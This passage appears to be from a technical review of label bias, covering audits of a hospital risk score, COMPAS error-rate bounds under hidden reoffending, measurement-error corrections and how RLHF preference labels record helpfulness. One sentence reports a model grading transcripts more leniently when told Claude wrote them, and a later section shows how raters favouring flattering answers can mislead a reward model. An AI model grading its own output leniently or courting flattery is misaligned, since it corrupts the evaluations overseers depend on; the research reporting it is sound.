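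Doctors made the final decisions on enrolment but corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the tool's data and training process but replacing the cost label with an index that combined cost and health. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

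That figure probably makes the new label look somewhat better than it is. The index included health, so a smaller gap in illnesses was expected, and clinical measurements would have been a more independent test. The audit also identifies the sickest patients, who may not be the ones who would benefit most. Health systems that use such scores assume they are, and the audit did not test that assumption.

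Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable for a programme that aimed partly to save money. Cost becomes a substitute for need when a hospital uses the score to find the patients who most need care.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared larger and smaller models on a public version of the same data, so their comparison extends the audit but does not repeat it on new patients. They also cite a 2021 study by Pierson and colleagues, on racial differences in pain, as one case in which training on the true outcome instead of a proxy reduced inequality and improved accuracy.

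### Retraining on several labels

Sometimes several labels are defensible and nobody can say which is closest to the concept. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, developed a way to count the people whose treatment depends on the choice. They train a model on each label, put the scores on a common scale and combine them. With three labels, the combined score is

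α₁·s₁(X) + α₂·s₂(X) + α₃·s₃(X)

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three models' scores and the weights α are zero or more and add up to 1. The programme then takes a fixed number of people with the highest combined scores. An optimisation method finds the best and worst rank that each person could have under any weights. People whose selection depends on the weights are "ambiguous", while those who are always selected or never selected are "stable".

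The method includes training on a single label, which is the case where that label gets all the weight. A mixture can select someone whom neither label would select alone. Suppose a programme has one place, and two models, each trained on one label, give Ann scores of 90 and 20, Ben 20 and 90, and Cara 60 and 60. The first model selects Ann and the second selects Ben, but averaging their scores selects Cara, who has 60 while Ann and Ben each have 55.

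Some agencies already combine predictions of several outcomes. The Allegheny Housing Assessment ranks homeless people for housing services by adding up predictions of three outcomes over the next 12 months: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied the method to the public version of the hospital data, using the same three labels. Changing the weights altered the outcome for nearly 5% of patients. Using slightly less accurate models of a single label could change the outcome for a little over 2% when the label was total cost, and a little over 1% when it was chronic illness. The comparison is rough because, by their formulas, the first figure is a share of all patients and the other two are shares of those selected. When the programme had places for 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were the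 same whatever the weights.

A similar test for recidivism would need records of rearrest, reconviction and return to prison for one group of released people over the same follow-up window. The researcher would train a model on each label with the same features, then select the same number of people with each model, such as the 20% with the highest scores. A fixed cut-off of 50% predicted risk would exaggerate the disagreement between the models. Of the American cohort released in 2012, 70.8% were arrested within five years but only 45.8% went back to prison, so a person of average risk would count as "high risk" on one label and "low risk" on the other even if both models ranked them the same.

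The researcher should then look at who moves in and out of the selected group. Someone who ranks higher when the label is return to prison may be under strict supervision, and someone who ranks higher when the label is rearrest may live where prosecutors drop many charges. In each case, the change in rank could reflect the officials' behaviour as well as the person's own.

The National Academies' figures suggest where changes are likely. After five years, American Indian and Alaska Native people had rates of arrest, conviction and return to prison 14%, 18% and 13% higher than those of White people. For people of Asian, Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander origin, the rates were 7%, 27% and 38% lower. Features common in the second group could therefore lower a person's score much more under some labels than under others. Both groups are small, and the three rates cover different sets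 of states, so these figures are only a guide to what retraining might show.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues consider a stable decision strongly justified because it does not depend on an arbitrary choice of model. That is right only if the labels do not all share the same error. Rearrest, reconviction and many returns to prison all depend on the police catching someone. If police rarely solve burglaries in one town, burglars there may get low scores from all three models, and the procedure will classify those scores as stable.

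### Second measures of reoffending

An auditor can use self-reports, victim surveys or incident reports to find crimes that the police missed, or to learn how many they missed. These sources differ in which crimes they leave out and in whether the auditor can match them to a particular person's risk score.

| Source | What it adds to arrest records | What it misses | Can it be matched to a score? |
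|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Crimes that nobody reported or solved | Crimes that people hide or forget, and people who refuse an interview | Yes |
| Victim surveys | Crimes that victims did not report | Homicide, and crimes such as drug sales that have no victim to interview | Rarely, since victims often cannot name the offender |
| Incident reports | Reported crimes that did not lead to an arrest | Crimes that nobody reported to the police | Only where police have identified a suspect |

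Self-reports are the closest equivalent to the hospital's health records, because an auditor can interview people who have risk scores and compare the answers of those with equal scores. According to the National Academies, older studies of drug courts combined self-reports with arrest records, but recent studies of people leaving prison generally do not use self-reports. In one of the older studies, Harrell, Cavanagh and Roman (1998) found that the two sources gave largely comparable results.

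But similar overall results can hide differences between people. A man on parole has a strong reason to deny a burglary that nobody has connected to him, but little reason to deny one he has already been convicted of. If people mostly admit to crimes that the police know about, their answers will repeat the gaps in the arrest record. Interviews therefore need to be kept confidential, including from parole officers.

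Victim surveys are better suited to checking a label across areas or groups than to checking individual scores. For example, an auditor could compare robbery arrests in two districts with the robberies that residents describe in the survey. If the districts have equal numbers of robberies but one has twice as many arrests, the arrest label probably overstates the difference in offending. The comparison is less reliable if offenders travel between districts. Comparisons by race also rely on victims' descriptions of offenders, and a burglary victim may never see the burglar.

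An auditor can use incident reports to calculate the share of recorded crimes that lead to an arrest, as in the violent-crime study described earlier. This works poorly for drug possession, because the same search often produces both the incident report and the arrest, and offences that the police never discovered appear in neither record. The share would therefore be high in every district, even if officers searched people far more often in some than in others.

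An ideal second measure would not depend on the police or on anyone's willingness to talk. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe one for speeding, in which Cai and colleagues used mobile phone movements to estimate how often people sped. The rate of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after they adjusted for these estimates. Phones cannot detect most crimes, but the study shows how informative a measure with a separate source of error can be.

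### When two measures share a bias

A short calculation shows how falsely reassuring agreement can be when two measures share a source of error, as COMPAS and other arrest-based tools do. Suppose each measure is the sum of the concept, a bias and some random noise:

M₁ = Y* + B₁ + e₁

M₂ = Y* + B₂ + e₂

Suppose that the concept has a variance of 1, each bias a variance of 3 and each noise term a variance of 1, and that the three are uncorrelated. Each measure then has a correlation of 0.45 with the concept. If both measures have the same bias, so that B₁ equals B₂, their correlation with each other is 0.80. If their biases are unrelated, it is 0.20. The shared bias makes the measures look far more trustworthy, even though neither is more closely correlated with the concept.

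Arrests and convictions are both biased by where police patrol, and so are incident reports for drug offences. A high correlation between two of these measures shows that they record much of the same activity, which may be offending, policing or both.

Disagreement between two measures is often more useful than agreement, although it does not show which measure is wrong. In the hospital study, cost and illness disagreed, and the researchers needed other evidence to decide between them. They had clinical measurements, and the lower number of outpatient visits suggested which way the illness count erred. Auditors of risk assessment tools seldom know as much about how candidly different groups describe their crimes.

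Auditors can still work out how large a difference in candour would explain their results. Suppose that, among people with the same risk score, 40% in one district admit to a new offence, compared with 30% in another. If the same share really reoffended in both districts, then reoffenders in the second must be only three quarters as likely to admit it. Auditors could test this by interviewing people with known convictions and comparing what share in each district admit to having one. This would be only a partial check, because people may be more willing to admit a conviction than a crime that nobody discovered.

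## Audits when the intended outcome is never observed

For undetected crime, an auditor often has no second measure good enough to use. The auditor can still use existing records to narrow down how wrong a model might be, but only by making an explicit assumption about what those records miss.

An auditor who skips this step can misread even the direction of a trend, as the earlier experiments on income and offensive tweets showed. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found the same pattern in models that outline objects in images. When the researchers raised label corruption in face photographs from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the correct ones.

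### Bounds on the COMPAS error rates

A sensitivity analysis varies an assumption that nobody can check and shows which conclusions still hold. Fogliato and colleagues applied this method to COMPAS in 2020. They call people who reoffend without a new arrest on record "hidden recidivists", and α is the share of the whole group, including people who do not reoffend, that they make up. An α of 0.12 means that 12 of every 100 people in the group reoffended without a new arrest on record.

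To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that police never arrest an innocent person. Correcting the record then only moves people from "did not reoffend" to "reoffended". The value of α fixes how many people move, but nobody knows what scores those people had. The error rates therefore fall within a range, whose ends come from supposing that all the hidden recidivists had low scores or that none did.

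ProPublica treated a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of recidivism. Its counts for White defendants were as follows.

| White defendants | Low score | Medium or high score |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest | 461 | 505 |

Of these 2,454 people, 966 (39%) had a new arrest. The false positive rate was 23%, or 349 of the 1,488 people with no new arrest. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest who had a low score, was 48%, or 461 of 966. Among Black defendants, 51% had a new arrest, the false positive rate was 45%, and the false negative rate was 28%.

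Setting α to 0.12 for White defendants raises their reoffending rate to 51%, the same as the recorded rate for Black defendants. About 294 people with no new arrest then count as reoffenders, so the totals become 1,260 people who reoffended and 1,194 who did not.

If all 294 had medium or high scores, their scores were correct predictions that the arrest record counted as false positives. Only 55 of the 349 false positives are then real, and the true false positive rate is 55 out of 1,194, or 5%. If all 294 had low scores, all 349 false positives are real and the rate is 29%. Across the same two cases, the true false negative rate ranges from 461 out of 1,260, or 37%, to 755 out of 1,260, or 60%.

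The general formulas use p₀₀, p₀₁, p₁₀ and p₁₁ for the four cells of the table as shares of the group. The first digit is 1 for people with a new arrest, and the second is 1 for people with a medium or high score. An asterisk marks an error rate measured against reoffending instead of arrest:

(p₀₁ − α) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ FPR* ≤ p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

p₁₀ / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) ≤ FNR* ≤ (p₁₀ + α) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

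### Whether equal offending would close the racial gap

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) showed that the gaps in COMPAS error rates follow from applying a score without predictive bias to groups with different recidivism rates. Some people concluded that the gaps are a harmless by-product of those rates and would disappear if the groups reoffended equally often.

When α is 0.12, the two groups reoffend equally often, but the gaps in error rates remain. The true false positive rate is at most 29% for White defendants, compared with 45% for Black defendants. The true false negative rate is at least 37% for White defendants, compared with 28% for Black defendants. The gaps remain because COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 35% of White defendants and 59% of Black defendants. If the same share of each group reoffended, a difference this large would require at least one of the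 two error rates to differ between the groups.

One or both gaps would also be at least as large as in the arrest data. The gap in false positive rates narrows only if fewer than 23% of the White hidden recidivists had medium or high scores, and the gap in false negative rates narrows only if more than 52% did. These conditions cannot both hold, and if the share is between 23% and 52%, both gaps widen.

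If, for example, White hidden recidivists had the same mix of scores as White defendants with a new arrest, the false negative rate for White defendants would stay at 48%, but their false positive rate would fall from 23% to 16%. The gap between Black and White false positive rates would then grow from 21 points to 28. Among White defendants with medium or high scores, 77% would have reoffended, not the recorded 59%. The figure for Black defendants is 63%, so the same rating would understate the risk of White defendants relative to Black defendants.

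Equal reoffending is an assumption here, and the arrest data cannot confirm it. The calculation also uses ProPublica's original file. Barenstein's correction would somewhat change both the bounds and the value of α that equalises the groups.

### Which group has more hidden offending

Fogliato and colleagues assume that all the hidden recidivists are White. They describe this as a simplification, and it can also be read as extra hidden offending among White defendants compared with Black defendants. That fits the evidence on drug arrests, but for recorded robberies and assaults, police arrest a smaller share of Black offenders than of White offenders. In a supplement, they show that the same bounds apply to each group separately, so one can also use ProPublica's counts to examine the opposite case, in which all the hidden recidivists are Black.

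| Hidden recidivists | FPR, White | FPR, Black | FNR, White | FNR, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 45% | 48% | 28% |
| 12% of White defendants | 5–29% | 45% | 37–60% | 28% |
| 12% of Black defendants | 23% | 27–60% | 48% | 23–42% |
| 12% of both groups | 5–29% | 27–60% | 37–60% | 23–42% |

If all the hidden offending is among Black defendants, both gaps keep their direction, but the gap in false positive rates could shrink to 3 points or the gap in false negative rates to 6. They cannot both shrink that far, because the first requires every hidden recidivist to have had a medium or high score and the second requires every one to have had a low score. A larger α could close either gap alone. For example, the false positive rates would be equal if about 14% of Black defendants were hidden recidivists and all of them had medium or high scores.

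When both groups have hidden recidivists, their ranges of possible error rates overlap and either gap could reverse, though only under an odd combination of circumstances. White defendants could have the higher false positive rate only if nearly all their hidden recidivists had low scores and nearly all the Black hidden recidivists had medium or high scores. This pattern would also widen the gap in false negative rates. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that an auditor who allows for hidden offending in both groups has to assume limits on how much there is and how it is distributed across scores before saying which group has the higher true error rate.

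The bounds come from extreme cases, so they are probably wider than they need to be. Fogliato and colleagues simulated several ways in which the chance of getting caught might depend on a person's risk, and in each the hidden recidivists were spread across high and low scores. But arrest records alone cannot rule out the extreme cases.

### How little hidden offending it takes

The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person with the outcome above a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. COMPAS predicts rearrest with an AUC of about 0.69 in both racial groups. If 5% of White defendants reoffended without being rearrested, its AUC for reoffending in that group could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% did, it could be anywhere from 0.51, which is nearly useless, to 0.84, which is good.

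Defenders of COMPAS had pointed out that it was calibrated by race, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues tested this and found no significant difference between the groups. They then looked for the smallest number of White hidden recidivists, people who reoffended but were not rearrested, that would make the score fail the same test for reoffending. Twenty were enough if all of them had a score of 8, and 30 were enough if no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score were hidden.

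Those are worst cases, and another version of the test covers the best cases. COMPAS fails under some placements of the hidden recidivists when α is 0.04, and under every placement when α is about 0.07. Finding that scores are racially calibrated for arrests is therefore weak evidence that they are calibrated for crime.

By the same reasoning, a tool that appears biased may not be. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that overestimated the rearrest risk of White people relative to Black people. Among 31,607 White people, 13,552 had a recorded reoffence. If the right 1,001 of the others had also reoffended without being caught, the score would be calibrated, and those 1,001 would make up only 6.9% of all White reoffenders. An agency that lowered White people's scores to fit the arrest data might therefore introduce an error instead of removing one.

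Researchers have since put bounds on other unobservable quantities. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses COMPAS data to bound measures of counterfactual fairness, which concern how a person's score would have differed if, for instance, their race had been different. Whether rearrest is a good proxy for reoffending is a separate question.

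### Testing a score against a forbidden outcome

The test of discriminant validity by Coston, mentioned earlier, needs no assumption about the number of hidden recidivists. It checks whether a score predicts a permitted outcome, such as rearrest, better than a forbidden one, such as the defendant's race. For one permitted outcome, the procedure is:

1. Set aside part of the data and use it to convert the score into a probability of each outcome. The conversion, known as Platt scaling, fits a separate S-shaped curve for each one.
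2. For everyone in the remaining data, calculate the log loss for each outcome. This is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, so a confident mistake costs a lot.
3. Subtract each person's loss on the permitted outcome from their loss on the forbidden one.
4. Rank these differences by size, ignoring their signs, and test whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones.

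Suppose a score of 8 converts to a 60% chance of rearrest and a 30% chance of being under 25, and a 40-year-old with that score is rearrested. The loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, for rearrest and −ln 0.7, or 0.36, for age. Subtracting the rearrest loss from the age loss gives −0.15, so the score predicted age better for this person.

The one-sided test starts by assuming that the score predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as the permitted one. The score passes only if the data give strong evidence against this assumption. When there are several permitted outcomes, the test ranks all the losses for each person and checks whether the forbidden outcome tends to come last. An auditor who tests several models or forbidden outcomes has to use stricter thresholds, because each extra test is another chance for a score to pass by luck.

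Coston first tried the method on law school admissions. The model used applicants' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. When gender was added as a fourth outcome, it was the worst-predicted for 45.7% of people and the best-predicted for 2.4%, so the model passed for gender. It failed for race, recorded as White or non-White, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A second model, trained to make race hard for an opposing model to predict, also failed.

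COMPAS passed neither of its tests. Its AUC was 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. For age, the p-value was close to 1, so there was no sign that COMPAS predicts rearrest better than it predicts being under 25. For race, it was 0.0255, just above the 0.025 threshold that Coston used because there were two tests. An appendix lists the same comparison as a pass, so the race result is best treated as borderline. Coston also trained a new model on age, sex and criminal history, which failed the age test too.

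A failure is inconclusive because the procedure is designed to limit how often a faulty score passes, not how often a sound score fails. A sound score may fail because the sample is too small, or because the two outcomes are so closely related that the score predicts both about equally well. Coston recommends collecting more data first and then, if the score still fails, reconsidering what the model is supposed to predict.

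A pass would not show that rearrest is a good measure of reoffending either, because the test takes the permitted outcome as given.

### How base rates can decide the result

The average log loss depends on how common an outcome is as well as on how well the score predicts it. Take a forecast that ignores the score and gives everybody the same probability q, where q is the share of people with the outcome. Its average log loss is

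−q · ln q − (1 − q) · ln(1 − q)

This is 0.69 for an evenly split outcome and 0.25 for an outcome that 93% of people share, such as being White in the law school data. A score with no information about either outcome would therefore seem to predict race much better than it predicts above-median grades.

One of Coston's appendices treats high family income, which about 8% of applicants have, as the forbidden outcome. The model barely predicts income, with an AUC of 0.54 against 0.65 for grades. Yet its loss was lower for income than for grades for 92% of people, and it failed the test. A constant forecast would also give 92%. Giving everyone an 8% chance of high income produces a small loss for the 92% who don't have it, while a forecast near 50% for grades produces a loss of about 0.69 for everyone.

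One can gauge how much this matters for the main results by comparing the lead a forbidden outcome would have under constant forecasts with the average lead Coston reports, a comparison Coston's paper does not make. The lead is the loss on the permitted outcome minus the loss on the forbidden one, so a positive lead means the forbidden outcome looks better predicted.

| Forbidden outcome (share of people) | Permitted outcome (share of people) | Lead under constant forecasts | Lead reported |
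|---|---|---|---|
| White, law school (93%) | Above-median grades (50%) | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Under 25, COMPAS (21%) | Rearrest (45%) | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Black, COMPAS (51%) | Rearrest (45%) | 0.00 | −0.03 |

The 21% is an estimate from the performance figures that Coston reports. On that estimate, base rates alone would give age a lead of 0.17 over rearrest. The actual lead is smaller, so the COMPAS score reduced the loss more for rearrest than for age. The same is true of squared error, where base rates alone would give a lead of 0.08 and Coston's results show 0.06. The failure against age may therefore arise because fewer people are under 25 than are rearrested.

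COMPAS may still depend heavily on age. Its AUC for youth, 0.69, is almost as high as its AUC for rearrest, 0.70, and the two are comparable because AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is. Checking whether the score predicts rearrest among people of the same age would show more directly whether it contains anything besides age.

Base rates hardly affect the race comparison for COMPAS, because both outcomes are close to evenly split. In the law school data, they account for most of the lead for race, but the AUC, which doesn't depend on base rates, is still cause for concern, at 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades. The model trained to conceal race is harder to judge, because it failed the audit just as clearly even though its AUC for race was only 0.64, close to its values for the permitted outcomes. When race is compared with grades alone, even a model with no information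 about race would fail unless its average loss on grades were below about 0.25.

Coston uses Platt scaling to try to remove the effect of base rates, and an appendix compares results with and without it. The law school model passes the audit against race without scaling and fails with it. Coston takes this to mean that scaling reveals information about race that is hidden in the raw score. But scaling also fits each forecast to the base rate of its outcome, so a score with no information becomes a constant forecast, which has a low loss whenever the outcome is very common or very rare.

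Another appendix checks the procedure by treating final grades as forbidden, and the model correctly fails. Both outcomes in that check are about evenly split, so the check could not have exposed the problem. No appendix subtracts the loss of a constant forecast.

Base rates can also help a score pass. About 17% of the people released from federal prisons in PATTERN's validation sample had a violent rearrest within three years. Forecasting that rate for everyone gives a loss of 0.46. If half of a similar population were Black, forecasting a 50% chance of being Black for everyone would give a loss of 0.69. A score with no information about violence could then pass the test against race, even if it contained some information about race.

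An auditor could reduce the problem by measuring how much the score improves on a constant forecast for each outcome, then comparing the improvements. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a constant forecast has less loss when the outcome is rare, which leaves less room for improvement. Choosing permitted and forbidden outcomes that are about equally common would make it fairer.

### Models of the measurement error

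Stronger assumptions about how a label goes wrong can turn a wide range into a single estimate. If police miss the same share of White reoffenders at every score, the false positive rate for White defendants is 16% when α is 0.12, rather than somewhere between 5% and 29%.

Fogliato and colleagues used the COMPAS data to estimate, in two ways, what share of reoffenders police miss. The first method assumes that at least some people are certain to reoffend, so the highest predicted chance of arrest can be taken as the rate at which police catch reoffenders. It implied that police missed 12% to 18% of White reoffenders, depending on the type of model. The second assumes that a person's recorded features fully determine whether they reoffend, and it gave 54% or 55%. Both methods used the same arrests, and the researchers thought the assumptions were unlikely to hold in practice.

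Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, offer a wider choice of assumptions. As in the earlier formula for arrests, let g be the share of reoffenders whom the label misses and f the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly counts. If both are the same for everybody, then

E[Y*|X] = (E[Y|X] − f) / (1 − f − g)

Finding f and g requires two "anchors", facts about the concept that come from outside the data. An auditor might know that some people have no chance of the outcome, that some are certain to have it, or what share of the population has it.

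Suppose that no one in a certain group reoffends, but 5% of them have an arrest. Then f, the share of non-reoffenders who have an arrest, is 5%. An outside study finds that 40% of the whole population reoffends, while 29% have an arrest. Then g, the share of reoffenders who have no arrest, must be 35%, and someone with a 44% chance of arrest has a 65% chance of reoffending.

Guerdan and colleagues tested their correction in simulations where a model trained on the true outcome was right 77% of the time. The corrected model was right 73% to 75% of the time when the error rates were known, and 65% to 69% when the researchers estimated them. An uncorrected model was right 51% to 75% of the time and did best when both kinds of error were equally common. In that case, correcting with estimated rates made the predictions less accurate.

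They also used data from real trials of health insurance and job training, where they knew the outcomes and introduced errors themselves. The correction worked poorly whenever it relied on the assumption that some people were certain to have the outcome. In the insurance trial, the highest estimated risk of a new chronic illness was only about 85%. The researchers could find this out because they had the true outcomes, which an auditor of a recidivism tool would not have.

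Assuming fixed error rates also rules out the differences between people that define label bias. Guerdan and colleagues partly relax this assumption by letting the rates depend on the decision made about a person. Among patients without medical need in the hospital data discussed earlier, they found that high cost wrongly indicated need for 64% of those who had joined the care programme and 37% of those who had not. Closer medical supervision may have raised the costs of those who joined.

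Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, let the errors vary with a person's features. Their models treat the true outcome as an unknown quantity and describe how it produces the label. The analyst supplies prior distributions, which give the likely values of each part of that description in advance. The data can correct only some of these priors, and the rest have to come from good outside knowledge.

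They tried this on the simulation of policing and neighbourhoods by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. Two priors mattered most, one for how neighbourhood relates to behaviour and one for how behaviour leads to arrest. When both were centred on the true values, the model was about as accurate as one trained on behaviour itself, and its errors were unrelated to neighbourhood. When the first prior was wrong, the model's scores were again systematically too high or too low depending on the neighbourhood. Nobody knows the right value for real crime, and the researchers write that predictions of crime from arrests are "always skewed by our prior assumptions about crime".

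Their second example, diabetes, had better outside evidence. An earlier study estimated that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured Americans with the disease. Mikhaeil and colleagues used these figures to set how severe the disease must be before someone in each group is diagnosed. They trained their measurement model on diagnoses alone, then checked it against a health survey that measured blood sugar. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk, and adding insurance status as a feature made this worse for uninsured people. The measurement model's predictions closely matched the true rates in both groups.

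If the outside evidence is weaker, an analyst can vary the doubtful values and see how much the predictions change. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) includes this step in its method. It first recovers the relationship between true and recorded outcomes under stated assumptions, then adds parameters for how far each assumption might be wrong. For one assumption, the resulting error grows roughly in proportion to the violation, so a small violation causes limited error. The analyst still has to judge from other evidence how large the violation could be.

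## What a preference label records

Helpfulness is less clear-cut than reoffending, because whether a chatbot's answer is helpful depends on who asked, what they needed and sometimes what happened when they took the advice. Developers still need something they can record. For language models, they often use a preference label, which is a judgment by a rater, a user or another model that one answer is better than another.

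### From a choice to a reward

Developers use preference labels in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually works as follows:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater chooses the better one.
3. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to many such choices, so that it can give any answer a score.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

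To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Suppose 100 raters compare two explanations of a tax form, and 73 choose explanation a. Training adjusts the scores r to make these choices as likely as possible, by minimising the average of −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). That average is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.58 if a's score is higher by 1, and 0.67 if it is higher by 2, so the best gap is about 1.

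Scores of 2 and 1 fit the choices exactly as well as scores of −8 and −9. Oprea and Bâra (2026) explain in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that a reward model learns to rank two answers without learning whether either is good. They add that a rater may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, but the model receives only the final choice. If the 73 raters chose explanation a because it was friendlier, it gets the same score as if they had chosen it because it was correct. In the earlier notation, Y is the recorded choice, and Y* is whether the answer really is more helpful.

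### Choices that define the label

A preference label depends on as many decisions as a recidivism measure does. Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that adds up her unpaid invoices. One answer immediately gives a tidy formula that miscounts partly paid invoices. The other first asks how she records part payments. The second answer is more helpful if she has any partly paid invoices, but many ways of recording a preference would favour the first.

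| Decision | Example | What "helpful" can come to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Which event counts | A rater must choose one of two answers | Better than one rival, by an unknown margin |
| When to record it | A user clicks thumbs-up straight after reading | Pleasing at first reading |
| Who judges | A rater who does not use spreadsheets | Convincing to a non-expert |
| What the instructions ask | Choose the less harmful answer | Safe, even if useless |
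| What the alternative is | Both answers contain an error | Less obviously wrong |

A preference label may record a choice between two answers, a rating on a scale, a thumbs-up or another model's judgment, and these can conflict. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 1971 in which people chose one option over another but rated the rejected option higher. A choice also doesn't show how strong the rater's preference was. According to *MixDPO* (2026), methods for handling diverse preferences generally assume that everyone's preferences are equally strong or reliable. Thumbs-up labels also leave out users who don't click.

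When the judge is a model, the label reflects that model's biases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

A preference label can depend on when the user gives it, just as a measured recidivism rate depends on how long the study follows people. The shop owner might click thumbs-up as soon as the formula produces a total. A month later, after her accountant has found the mistake, she might give the same answer a thumbs-down. Waiting would produce a better label in her case, but fewer users would reply, and a developer would find it harder to trace a bad outcome to one answer.

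Raters differ in values as well as expertise. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Ali and colleagues showing that the raters' demographics, the rating scale and the way disagreement is handled can all change how the trained model behaves.

Raters can also interpret the same instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so asking each rater the same question twice would not reveal the difference.

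Finally, the label depends on which other answer the rater sees. If both answers to the shop owner contain a faulty formula, one of them is still marked as better. The tidy formula would also often beat a blunt refusal, and those wins would raise its score even though they aren't evidence of whether it works.

### When raters have no settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether raters' responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on a 1964 study by Converse, who found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the person responds without holding a view. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant, and from measurement artefacts,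 such as answers from raters who misread the task.

The researchers first examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers out of 100. In 683 pairs of ratings, the same person had scored nearly identical material twice, and in 20% of those pairs the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of these inconsistent pairs, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine view that was still forming.

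One person scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The 57% figure comes from ratings that the researchers had already selected for being inconsistent, so it does not estimate how common non-attitudes are in general. The researchers also relied on the content being rated to classify the inconsistencies. They treated large swings on a greeting as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people little to have a view about, but a rater who used the scale differently from one day to the next would produce the same swings.

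Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, also out of 100. In each of three pairs, the two prompts made the same request in different words. When one person rated both versions, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

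Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether this affects the final labels. They measured how much each person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as a type of crime, and divided that by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. People with below-median variation rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the rest, and the correlation between variation and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the high-variation raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts.

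An appendix describes a simulation behind this kind of result, in which the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 prompts changed verdict when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Leaving out either half therefore changes many of a small panel's verdicts. Removing raters at random would give a baseline for judging how much of the 18.6% comes from inconsistency itself.

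### Whether noisy choices average out

Individual choices can be unreliable while their average is still informative. Suppose 60% of raters have settled views, and 70% of their choices go to the more accurate of two answers. The other 40% choose at random. The accurate answer then wins 62% of all comparisons. The random choices reduce its lead in Bradley-Terry score from 0.85 to 0.49, but it still ranks first, and collecting more labels makes that ranking more certain.

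Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a general version of this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The learned scores rank answers by their average value to the raters if the noise in how raters value each answer is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, and a mild further condition holds. Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of the argument. They say that choosing a over b in 75% of contexts shows a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible.

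Averaging fails when unsettled raters lean in one direction. If the accurate answer is the less flattering one, and the unsettled 40% choose the more flattering answer nine times out of ten instead of choosing at random, the accurate answer wins only 46% of comparisons. A larger sample then makes the reward model more likely to rank the two answers in the wrong order.

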